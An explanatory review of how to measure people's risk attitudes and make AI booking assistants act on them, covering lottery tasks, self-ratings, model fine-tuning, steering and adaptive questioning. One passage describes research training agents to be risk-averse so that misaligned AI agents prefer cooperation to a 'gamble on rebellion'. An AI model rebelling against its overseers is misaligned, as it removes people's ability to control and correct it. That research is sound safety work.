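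Of the 16 possible relationships between the four paid tasks and four measures of household finances, only one was statistically significant, compared with 14 of 16 for the self-ratings. Correcting for noise made the existing relationships stronger but did not generally produce new ones. But all four tasks were weakly related to how strictly people said they had kept their distance from others during the pandemic.

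The difficulty of the tasks explains some of this failure, but apparently not most of it. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who made no mistakes on the checks and gave the instructions the highest score for clarity. In this group, answers on two of the four tasks were related to owning investments at the 5 percent significance level. One of these tasks, a list much like Holt and Laury's, had a coefficient of 10 points, close to the financial rating's 13. The tasks still predicted savings and debt poorly.

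Official records remove the problem of exaggerated behaviour, but these date from January 2020, a few months before people rated themselves, so they do not show that self-ratings can predict later behaviour. Someone who already owned shares could have remembered this and inferred that they were fairly willing to take financial risks. Frey and colleagues suggest that people do answer such questions by recalling episodes from their own lives, which would also explain why the ratings are so stable. A summary of past behaviour is useful to an assistant when the new decision resembles the old ones, but less useful when the decision is unfamiliar, such as booking a connecting flight for the first time.

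Self-ratings do not always predict behaviour either. Bokern and colleagues review a study of 1,122 Dutch adults in which none of the measures, including the general and financial ratings, was significantly related to any of six reported behaviours. Different people completed different tasks, which left fewer participants for each comparison. In a study of 760 rural households in Thailand, no measure was significantly related to more than three of eleven behaviours. The evidence for self-ratings therefore comes from the larger samples, and it shows only modest differences between groups. Even in the German survey, many people who called themselves cautious with money owned shares.

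Lottery tasks may perform poorly partly because they show people every outcome and its exact probability, which rarely happens elsewhere. In more recent slides, Crosetto describes an experiment in which people kept a diary of the risks they took or avoided each day for two weeks, and also made choices with different amounts of information. The diaries correlated significantly with choices where people knew the outcomes but not the probabilities, but not with choices where the probabilities were stated. Crosetto warns that the experiment was probably too small to settle the matter. If the pattern holds up, telling a traveller that a connection fails 60 percent of the time would make the question precise but less like the decisions travellers face, because airlines don't tell them those odds.

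## What happens when language models are fitted to human risk choices?

A developer who has settled on a measure of the traveller's attitude to risk still has to make the agent act on it, because many agents run on a language model with risk tendencies of its own. Researchers have tried describing the person in the prompt, training the model on choices between lotteries, and training it on written statements about risk. They have mostly checked the results with more lottery questions. Only a few studies have looked at what the model does when carrying out a task.

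### Predicting what people choose

*SimBench*, a 2025 benchmark of how well models simulate people, includes a set of human lottery choices called choices13k. In it, 14,711 American online workers answered 14,568 questions, with about 17 answers to each. As an incentive, workers received 10 percent of whatever their chosen lottery paid. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned (trained further) on a broader collection of 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

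*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) scores predictions by the squared error between the predicted and actual share of people who pick an option, and by whether both shares fall on the same side of 50 percent. By the second measure, a prediction of 95 percent counts as correct when the true figure is 55. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a small Gemma model fine-tuned on human choices had a mean squared error of 0.016, or a typical miss of about 13 percentage points. Rewarding the same model for reasoning its way to an accurate prediction worked less well.

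These scores describe groups, but an assistant has to predict one traveller's choices. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) focuses on individuals, and its tests use participants, or whole tasks, left out of training.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested whether language models could reproduce a person's risk choices from a few facts about that person. They used four existing surveys and did not train a model. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer the same nine or ten lottery questions as that respondent. They do not report whether the respondents were paid. To score the models, they estimated the risk-aversion parameter $\rho$ from the real and the simulated choices.

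| Survey | People | $\rho$, real choices | $\rho$, GPT-4o | $\rho$, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka (taxi drivers) | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In Sydney, an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars would be worth about 45 dollars to the average respondent, but GPT-4o's predictions imply a value of only 25. The models predicted too much caution everywhere except Hong Kong, where o1-mini predicted too little. Prompting in Chinese made the predictions worse, even though most of the Hong Kong and Nanjing data were collected in Chinese. For example, GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

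Both models are now old, and newer ones may err in the other direction. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to estimate a person's preferences and choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 5 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same risk-neutral choices for everyone, as if it had no estimate of human preferences. An assistant built on it would take more risk than most people like unless something else prevented it.

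### Acting for a described person

A fuller description of the person seems to help with easy questions but not with lotteries. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 400 character sketches written by another language model, so no real people supplied choices.

When asked to classify the characters, Llama called 44 percent of the men risk-loving and 4 percent of the women. It also put 6.33 dollars of a 10-dollar stake into shares for men and 5.11 dollars for women. Studies of people often find that men are more willing to take risks, but a label that depends this heavily on sex looks like a stereotype.

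Liu and colleagues then had the models choose in character between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. The differences almost vanished. Llama's exponent for gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women; an exponent above 1 means a taste for risk. Its loss-aversion parameter was about 0.5 for both, which means that losses had less weight than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people was 2.25.

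To improve on this, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They gave each character a risk label by the same method as in the first test. The better answer was a statement that fitted the character's label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the worse answer was one that didn't. The models therefore learned from opinions about risk, and the labels came from a language model too.

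The training moved some parameters in the intended direction, but not far enough. One of the new test characters is Emma, an accountant in Melbourne who avoids speculation and likes government bonds. For cautious characters like her, Llama's loss-aversion parameter rose from 0.32 to 0.55, and its exponent for gains fell from 1.220 to 1.212. Llama still chose like someone who enjoys gambling and gives losses less weight than gains.

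Part of the reported improvement is also doubtful. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a higher exponent for losses makes a person more averse to risk, but they treat it as a taste for risk. For the boldest characters, training raised this exponent from 1.14 to 1.24. Leaving probability weighting aside, that raises the amount someone would pay to avoid an even chance of losing 100 dollars from about 54 dollars to 57.

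### Training towards a chosen attitude

If the developer already knows the traveller's utility function, a formula can generate as many training choices as the model needs. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried this in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, after inferring from the choices of six small models which utility functions they already followed.

For the reverse step, they asked each model to choose between randomly generated pairs of hypothetical lotteries. They then fitted many families of utility function with the logit model described earlier, and tested the fits on held-out choices. The best function predicted 94 percent of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60 percent of those of a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so a risk parameter fitted to the second model means very little. The same check would be worth running on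 a traveller's answers.

To change the models' attitudes, Wang and colleagues picked target functions and compared three methods:

- **Instructions.** Asking for an aggressive or cautious attitude moved the models a long way on a 13-question finance questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score went from 23 to 45 or 16. This sets a direction but not an amount.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Showing a model up to 40 choices made by the target function did not help it predict further ones.
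- **Fine-tuning.** After DPO on the target's choices, the models matched between 85 and 98 percent of new ones, depending on the model and the target.

Those accuracies are only a rough measure of how closely a model matched its target's attitude to risk. Two of the targets had a $\rho$ of 0.71 and 1, which make an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars worth about 38 and 32 dollars respectively. The two targets imply different choices on this gamble only when the sure offer is between those amounts, so a model could confuse them and still score well.

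None of the training choices came from people. Wang and colleagues expect to get the target function by surveying the user, which assumes that the survey would measure it properly.

Some of the fine-tuned models also answered a questionnaire about risks in different areas of life. Their answers differed most on financial risks and less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. Training on money lotteries might therefore barely change an assistant's attitude to missed connections. The questionnaire also covered only what the models said they would do.

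Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, came closer to testing action. They wanted to make misaligned AI agents prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a gamble on rebellion, so the attitude concerned the agent's own resources. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with an exact utility function, under which a 50% chance of $100 is worth $38. They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if the description were always in the prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on lottery questions, with answers calculated from the same function.

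The tests changed the format of the question in one of four ways. They placed the decision inside a longer piece of work, expressed the probabilities in words, removed the menu of options, or required the model to act through a software tool. Averaged over these four formats, the best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the copies trained on lotteries. When there was no menu, the lottery-trained models often answered in the format used in their training and put the whole budget into the gamble.

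On the Gemma models, however, lottery training did as well as character training or better. The Qwen figures also overstate the benefit of character training, since they come from the best of twelve descriptions. The trained attitude carried over only weakly to choices about another user's money, which are the kind an assistant faces.

### Ethics training and caution

A developer can also change a model's attitude to risk by accident. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five hypothetical tasks, including a self-rating and an investment game. They then fine-tuned five of them on fewer than 200 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, which included no human risk choices.

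Mistral-7B changed the most. In one task, it could invest any part of 10 dollars in an asset with a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times as much. Its average investment fell from 5.65 dollars to 1.05 after fine-tuning. When told to be risk-loving, the original model invested 8.16 dollars and the fine-tuned one invested nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in a model's score on ethics questions lowers its risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent. I would not rely on that figure for current models. It comes from only five models. Mistral changed a great deal, while GPT-4o, which already scored above 90 percent on ethics, hardly changed. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning on any text.

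They did look for an effect outside the gambles, by having versions of Mistral read companies' earnings calls and forecast capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full ethics training. The drop could reflect caution, but the model may simply have become worse at forecasting, since its new forecasts were almost uncorrelated with the old ones and no longer predicted spending to a statistically significant degree.

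### A loss function shaped by prospect theory

Researchers have also built findings from gambling experiments directly into the formula that a training program optimises. The best-known example is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). KTO needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers.

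For each answer, the program computes $r$, the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since training began. It compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, which is roughly the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. The value of the answer is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r - z_0)\bigr) & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r)\bigr) & \text{for a bad one} \end{cases}$$

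where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, $\beta$ controls how quickly it flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad answers. Training raises the average value. If $\lambda_D = 1$, moving $\beta(r - z_0)$ from 0 to 2 raises the value of a good answer by 0.38, while moving it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10.

KTO takes its reference point and the flattening of its value curve from prospect theory, but leaves out much of the rest. It has no probability weighting, and it replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power curve with one that is easier to optimise. Loss aversion is optional, and the recommended settings give good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones.

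KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that prospect theory describes the people giving the verdicts. KTO might work well simply because the flattening also makes the program largely ignore answers that are very hard to fit, some of which will be mislabelled.

KTO does not give a model a human attitude to risk. It applies its curve to changes in the probability of an answer, not to hours of travel or dollars. If customers approved of every short layover, KTO would train an assistant to recommend short layovers.

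A follow-up, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), adds the probability weighting that KTO left out. It argues that a common method for stabilising reinforcement learning, which limits how far an answer's probability can move in one step, happens to mimic the way people distort probabilities. Versions of DPO and KTO with this distortion built in could match methods that keep generating new answers, even though they were trained on a fixed set. The paper again judged success by the quality of the answers and did not test risk-taking.

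### From answers to actions

Ouyang and colleagues found that, among the 50 models they studied, those that described themselves as risk-loving tended to take more risk in the other tasks. This doesn't show that changing a model's description of itself will change how much risk it takes.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested that directly on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They applied the same pattern while a model filled in questionnaires and while it played two games, the balloon game described earlier and a card game in which turning over a losing card ends the round. The table shows how often patterns from different sources had a clear effect in the intended direction.

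| Source of the pattern | Questionnaire answers | Choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions for playing a game boldly or cautiously | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |

Descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played. Patterns from a model's own choices had large effects on play, but only 7 percent of the effect carried over from one game to the other. Instructions seemed to change both self-reports and play, but when Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues, such as references to larger quantities, only 32 percent of the effect on play remained. An assistant built on one of these models could therefore describe the traveller's caution accurately and still book the flight with the short layover.

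Larger models look more consistent across tasks, though the evidence is thin. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had a hundred people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2) steer a simulated drone, triage patients and invest money. Each person and model also rated how dangerous the situation was, so that the researchers could distinguish boldness from misjudging the danger.

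Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings, which is not statistically significant. The models also covered a much narrower range than the people did, so a company couldn't suit all its customers by picking a different model for each.

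Mikaelson and colleagues find that, for the newest models, even lottery answers depend on the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when a gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but valued it about 8 percent below its expected value when the average was 10 million. Opus 5's discount rose from about 5 percent to 15. It was also the least stable of four leading models, and the value it gave the 20-token gamble moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time.

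Lottery answers may not predict what a model does as an agent, and the more realistic scenarios suggest one reason. When a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, cautious models stayed cautious however the question was worded. When the bad outcome was only a lower number, such as less revenue, small changes in wording could change the choice. A booking assistant might therefore treat a 20-hour journey differently if it were told that the traveller would miss a wedding.

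## What could supplement or replace hypothetical choices?

An assistant that follows its instructions perfectly will still book the wrong tickets if its developer has misjudged the traveller's attitude to risk. To judge that attitude more accurately, the developer could improve the hypothetical questions or use other evidence, such as self-ratings, past bookings and plain instructions.

### Better questions

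Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against hypothetical choices but offer three principles for developers who use them anyway. Questions should concern the area of life in which the assistant will act, capture broad preferences instead of fine distinctions, and resemble the decisions the person will really face.

There is good support for asking people about risk in the area of life where the decision will be made. In Dohmen and colleagues' German survey, the best predictor of a behaviour was typically people's rating of their willingness to take risks in the same area of life, although their rating of their general willingness helped to predict all the behaviours. A flight assistant should therefore ask about journeys, not money.

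The second principle makes more sense for scores than for questions. Sorting people into a few classes loses little information. If scores follow a normal distribution, five well-placed classes preserve about 92 percent of the variation between people, and three about 81 percent. Most of the variation in a typical lottery task is error, so a finer scale would mainly record that error. But one coarse question usually gives a less reliable score than several precise ones, so a developer might do better to ask the precise questions and round the result.

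An assistant could follow the third principle by learning from the user's choices among its ordinary recommendations. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that in the early stages it could show a few options chosen to reveal the user's attitude to risk. A traveller who picks one of three real tickets will take that journey, so the choice is not hypothetical. But most people book only a few flights a year, and the most informative tickets may not include the best one for the traveller.

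### Choosing the next question

An adaptive questionnaire uses each answer to choose the next question. The program starts with a set of attitudes that the traveller might have and a probability for each. For every question it could ask, it calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty. It asks the best question, updates the probabilities and repeats the process. A common measure is the expected information gain of a question $q$:

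$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(a \mid q) - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H(a \mid q, \theta)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $\theta$ is a possible attitude, and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for an answer as unpredictable as a coin flip and 0 for a certain one. The first term favours questions whose answers the program cannot predict. The second penalises questions that people would answer erratically even if their attitude were known.

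Suppose the traveller is choosing between a journey that is certain to take 14 hours and one that takes either 8 or 20. They will accept the gamble once the chance of 8 hours reaches some threshold, and the program assigns equal probability to thresholds of 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent. It also assumes that one answer in ten is a mistake. The table shows the expected information from three possible questions, at the start and after the traveller has refused the gamble at 60 percent.

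| Chance of the 8-hour journey | Information at the start (bits) | Information after a refusal at 60% (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The program asks about 60 percent first because that question splits the candidate thresholds evenly. After the refusal, the thresholds of 65 and 75 percent have a probability of 45 percent each, and the other two have 5 percent each. The best second question is therefore about 70 percent. If the traveller accepts that gamble, the probability that their threshold is 65 percent rises to 75 percent. A question about 50 percent would barely have helped to distinguish between the two leading candidates.

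*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a procedure of this kind. In simulations, the procedure's estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a paid survey of 2,000 people representative of the US population, it measured individuals' risk attitudes more accurately and in less time, and the estimates were more stable over time. It also found a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods did. This is some evidence against the view that the link comes only from errors, because a more accurate method should then have found a weaker link.

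When people are paid for their answers, adaptive questions can give them a reason to mislead the program. Someone might pretend to love gambles so that later questions offer larger sure amounts. A traveller who answers hypothetical questions gains nothing by doing this.

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, compared well-chosen questions with random ones. Their simulated person judges a risk by combining its average cost with the average of its worst outcomes:

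$$V = \gamma \times \text{average} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{average of the worst } (1-\kappa) \text{ share}$$

In the main test, $\gamma$ was 0.25 and $\kappa$ was 0.3. Someone with these values would find the short-layover ticket as burdensome as a journey sure to take 17.5 hours, and the long-layover ticket as burdensome as one sure to take 15.6 hours.

The program had 36 candidate attitudes to risk, including the right one, and 500 possible questions with two options each. It took up to 5,000 rounds to settle on the right candidate when it picked questions at random, but settled much sooner when it picked the questions that best separated the most likely candidates.

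Real travellers would be harder to question than the simulated person, who never made a mistake. In further tests, Cheng and colleagues left the true attitude off the list, and the program settled on the nearest candidate and treated it as correct. This does little harm when the nearest candidate is close to the truth. But if a traveller distorts probabilities, their attitude might be far from every candidate, and the program could still become confident about one of them.

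Cheng and colleagues also prove that a single question can be enough to distinguish $L$ attitudes if the program already has a measure of how bad each outcome is for the person. Their construction uses $L$ options and $2L + 1$ possible outcomes. For five attitudes, a traveller would have to compare five tickets with a total of 11 possible journey times. The traveller would answer fewer questions, but the remaining one would be very hard.

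The calculations can also become difficult. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which is about group preferences, notes that the amount of computation needed to calculate information gain rises rapidly with the number of options and candidate questions. A flight assistant with one risk parameter and a few dozen questions is unlikely to have this problem.

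### Telling people what the question is about

Years of bookings might show an assistant which airlines a traveller likes and how much they will pay for a direct flight, but not how they feel about a missed connection. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a similar problem with a robot arm. People who show the robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. The robot's program identifies the features that the demonstrations neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and gives people a choice between movements that differ in those features.

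In simulations, this targeting recovered a better reward than standard adaptive questioning, by 13 percent on average after five questions and 11 percent after ten. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also tested naming the neglected feature in a short explanation and asking people to focus on it. Targeting and explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more. People found questions with explanations easier to answer and reported a lower workload. However, the researchers told the program which features needed attention, so the study shows how well these methods work when those features are identified perfectly.

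Explanations that name one feature to focus on could work poorly for questions about risk, because a risk attitude is a balance between the average journey time and the chance of a bad one. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to decide the balance themselves. In the simulations, questions with explanations sometimes stopped helping after the first few answers because they revealed nothing about how the person balanced the features. If an assistant asked a traveller to focus on missed connections, the answers might make the traveller look more cautious than they are.

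The wording of the question could matter too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether wording can bring people's answers closer to a reward model's assumptions. Two of its candidate questions are "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" With gambles, a good decision can have a bad outcome, so a developer who wants to learn a person's attitude to risk should ask about the decision.

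### Practice before choosing

People may answer badly because they have never seen how such gambles turn out. Practice might help, and Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested this with 97 economics students in Bari. The students chose between lotteries, completed 24 unpaid practice rounds, and then made the same choices again. In each practice round, they rolled a twenty-sided die and wrote down the result and what it would have paid. The experimenters chose the gamble in 12 rounds, and the students chose it in the other 12. Any choice made before or after practice could count for real money.

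Each student did this with a pick-one menu and a price list, each of which had two versions. The table shows how people's choices changed. A higher average means riskier choices on the menus but more cautious ones on the lists.

| Method | Average before | Average after | Became bolder | Became more cautious | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-gamble menu | 2.44 | 2.78 | 16 of 47 | 7 of 47 | 0.37 |
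| Six-gamble menu | 3.36 | 3.29 | 10 of 41 | 11 of 41 | 0.34 |
| Ten-row list | 5.76 | 5.47 | 10 of 42 | 5 of 42 | 0.69 |
| Twenty-row list | 11 | 11 | 12 of 39 | 14 of 39 | 0.73 |

Caferra and colleagues describe stronger changes with the price lists in their abstract, but their main statistical test showed no systematic shift on either list. The shift closest to significance was on the five-gamble menu, where people became slightly bolder (p = 0.051). In an earlier experiment, Gary Charness and colleagues used the same kind of practice with the six-gamble menu and also found a shift towards risk.

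The correlations suggest that practice changed people's order relative to one another more on the menus than on the lists. Caferra and colleagues think this reflects learning. Noise is just as plausible, because a menu records only one choice, while a list records ten or twenty. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without practice, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

On the price lists, students who made more mistakes recording their practice results ended up more cautious, even after the researchers accounted for their first answers. Each extra mistake was associated with about 0.07 more safe choices. Confused students may have chosen the safer option, or those who made mistakes may simply have been answering carelessly. Either way, a developer could use practice to spot travellers whose answers need checking.

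An app could make practice much quicker by simulating twenty trips on each ticket and showing the arrival times. But watching a simulated missed connection is not much like spending a night in an airport. There is also no good evidence yet that practice brings people's answers closer to what they would really choose.

### How quickly people answer

A traveller who takes the long layover after two seconds probably feels more strongly about it than one who hesitates for ten. Response times could help a developer separate strong preferences from near ties. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), they add the most information when preferences are strong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, someone has a 95 percent chance of picking an option that is three points better and a 99.8 percent chance of picking one that is six points better.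 A handful of choices could not distinguish these gaps, but response times might.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train reward models. It sorts each person's answers from fastest to slowest and fits scores so that faster answers tend to have larger gaps between the options' scores. It uses only the order within each person's answers, so reading slowly doesn't count as having weak preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method whose results are less sensitive to errors in the model of response times.

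Kaufmann and colleagues rightly argue that an AI system needs to know the strength of preferences to choose between a risky action and a safe one. But it could learn the wrong attitude to risk from response times on questions about sure outcomes, just as it could from the choices themselves. A traveller might pick 8 hours over 14 faster than 14 over 20 only because the first two numbers are easier to compare. The method would then fit a larger gap in value between 8 and 14 hours than between 14 and 20, and the assistant would be too willing to gamble.

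Response times from questions about gambles are more relevant. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, predict choices without assuming a particular utility function. Their method compares every option with a common reference. Suppose a traveller chooses ten times between ticket A and a reference ticket, and ten times between ticket B and the same reference, picking A eight times and B six times. For each ticket, the method takes the fifth-fastest time in which the traveller chose it, because five is half of the ten trials. If that time is three seconds for A and five for B, the method predicts that the traveller prefers A to B.

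The method counts all ten trials because it assumes that a person's momentary feelings vary symmetrically around their true preference. In half of the trials, then, the feeling in favour of A is stronger than the true preference, and those trials produce the fastest choices of A. The slowest of these choices indicates the strength of the true preference.

In two existing datasets, this method correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices between gambles, compared with at most 60 and 59 percent for standard models. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also cite a 2023 study by Garagnani in which several established risk tasks predicted choices no better than assuming that everyone maximises expected value.

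A flight assistant would have trouble using the method, because it requires people to answer the same question many times. It also produces a ranking rather than a risk parameter, so it cannot evaluate a ticket the traveller has never compared with the reference. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani extended the method to predict how often people choose each option, but the extension required a stronger assumption about errors and lost the original method's advantage.

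In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) fitted a standard model of response times to 199,157 choices by 1,388 people in 14 datasets. People's tendency to answer faster when one option was much better varied considerably between datasets. The model fitted poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or compared simple lotteries. It fitted satisfactorily when both lotteries had several non-zero outcomes, as the two flight tickets do, but adding response times hardly changed the estimates of people's preferences.

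Phones add their own problems. A ten-second pause could mean that the traveller was torn between two tickets, or that their train had arrived.

### How sure people are

The developer could also ask travellers how confident they are in each answer. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that when people were less sure of their best choice, their answers varied less with the probabilities and stayed closer to the middle. An unsure traveller might demand almost the same compensation for a 5 percent risk of a missed connection as for a 20 percent risk. A developer who ignored confidence could mistake this for an unusual fear of small risks.

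Chambers and colleagues note that low confidence can reflect uncertainty about one's own preferences, difficulty with the calculation or imperfect perception, but a confidence rating does not show which. People may also use the same confidence scale differently. In *Measuring decision confidence*, Arts et al. avoid the word "confidence" in one of their measures by letting people set the probability of receiving each option. Someone who is sure would give one option a probability of 100%, while someone who is torn might split the chances evenly.

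A few easy questions would help a developer interpret hesitation and doubt. For example, if one ticket is cheaper and also faster in every case, the choice should be obvious. A traveller who is slow or unsure on that question is probably confused or distracted, and the model should give their other answers less weight. A traveller who answers it quickly and with certainty but hesitates over the two original tickets is more likely to find those two almost equally good.

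### One question and five classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues would avoid most of these complications by asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The answer puts the person in one of five classes, each with a ready-made agent profile. To illustrate the profiles, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how early each agent would have its user arrive at the airport for an international flight.

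| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer then labels the actions available to the agent from extremely safe to extremely risky, using expert judgement or data. The agent can adjust to what the person does and says. If a cautious user keeps choosing riskier flights, the agent takes more risk with flights but not with investments. If the user's behaviour differs greatly from their self-rating, the agent can move them to another class.

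The proposal's main strengths are that the question is easy and the answers are fairly stable. But the answers correlate only weakly with choices between gambles, and grouping them into five classes doesn't remove the remaining error. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and a reliability of 0.61, someone whose answers would average 5 over many occasions would land outside the default class about a third of the time. The agent might then send an ordinary traveller to the airport an hour too early or too late.

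The general question also conflicts with Clatterbuck and colleagues' own advice to measure attitudes separately for each area of life. A question about willingness to take risks when travelling would be just as quick. The developer would have to reset the class boundaries for each area, because under the current ones even the average German rating for financial risks would count as additional risk aversion.

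A bigger weakness is the link from classes to actions, which Clatterbuck and colleagues set by hand. Suppose that at a certain airport, the chance of missing a flight is 4 percent for people who arrive two hours early, 1 percent at three hours, 0.5 percent at four and 0.4 percent at six. Arriving six hours early instead of four adds two hours of waiting and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who weights outcomes by their probabilities, this is worthwhile only if missing the flight is at least as bad as 2,000 hours of waiting. Arriving three hours early instead of two is worthwhile if missing the flight is at least as bad as 33 hours of waiting. The right arrival time therefore depends on the airport and on what the traveller would miss, as well as on their attitude to risk.

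Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a more systematic way to label actions, basing each profile's choice on a different part of the range of outcomes. The most cautious profile might compare journeys by their worst 5 percent of cases, and the default profile by the median. The median journey takes 20 hours with the short layover and 16 with the long one, so the default agent would buy the long layover. It would still do so if the short layover's chance of an 8-hour journey rose from 40 to 49 percent, even though the short layover would then average 14.1 hours and the long one 15.2. Rules like this can be a poor guide to what a person wants because they ignore so much of the range.

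An agent that learns from feedback may learn about a person's luck rather than their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking whether a layover was too long, too short or just right. A traveller on the short-layover ticket has a 60 percent chance of a 20-hour journey. If that happened, they would probably say the layover was too short, even if they would make the same choice again. The agent would also learn slowly, because it uses only flights to adjust its attitude to flights.

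Clatterbuck and colleagues report no trial of the proposal and call for more research on it. A useful trial would compare the agent's bookings with those users would have made themselves, and check whether the five profiles behave differently. The second check matters because, in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, describing a language model as a risk-taker changed its questionnaire answers but not how it played.

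### What past behaviour reveals

An assistant could look at what the traveller has done instead of asking about attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, particularly when the past decisions are of the same kind as the ones the assistant will make. Without records, the assistant could ask how early the traveller usually gets to the airport, or how often they miss flights. The answers may be inaccurate because people forget details, remember unusual trips better than ordinary ones, and may want to look sensible.

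Even accurate records can contain little information about rare events. Someone with a 2 percent chance of missing each flight has an 82 percent chance of catching ten in a row, while someone who leaves much less time, and has a 10 percent chance of missing each one, still has a 35 percent chance of doing so.

Records also tend to leave out the alternatives. If a traveller bought a ticket with a long layover, the assistant needs to know whether they turned down a riskier one. They may have looked only at the first three results, or their employer may have ruled out tight connections. Similarly, an investment app can look up every share a customer could have bought that day, but not which ones they considered or what savings they hold elsewhere.

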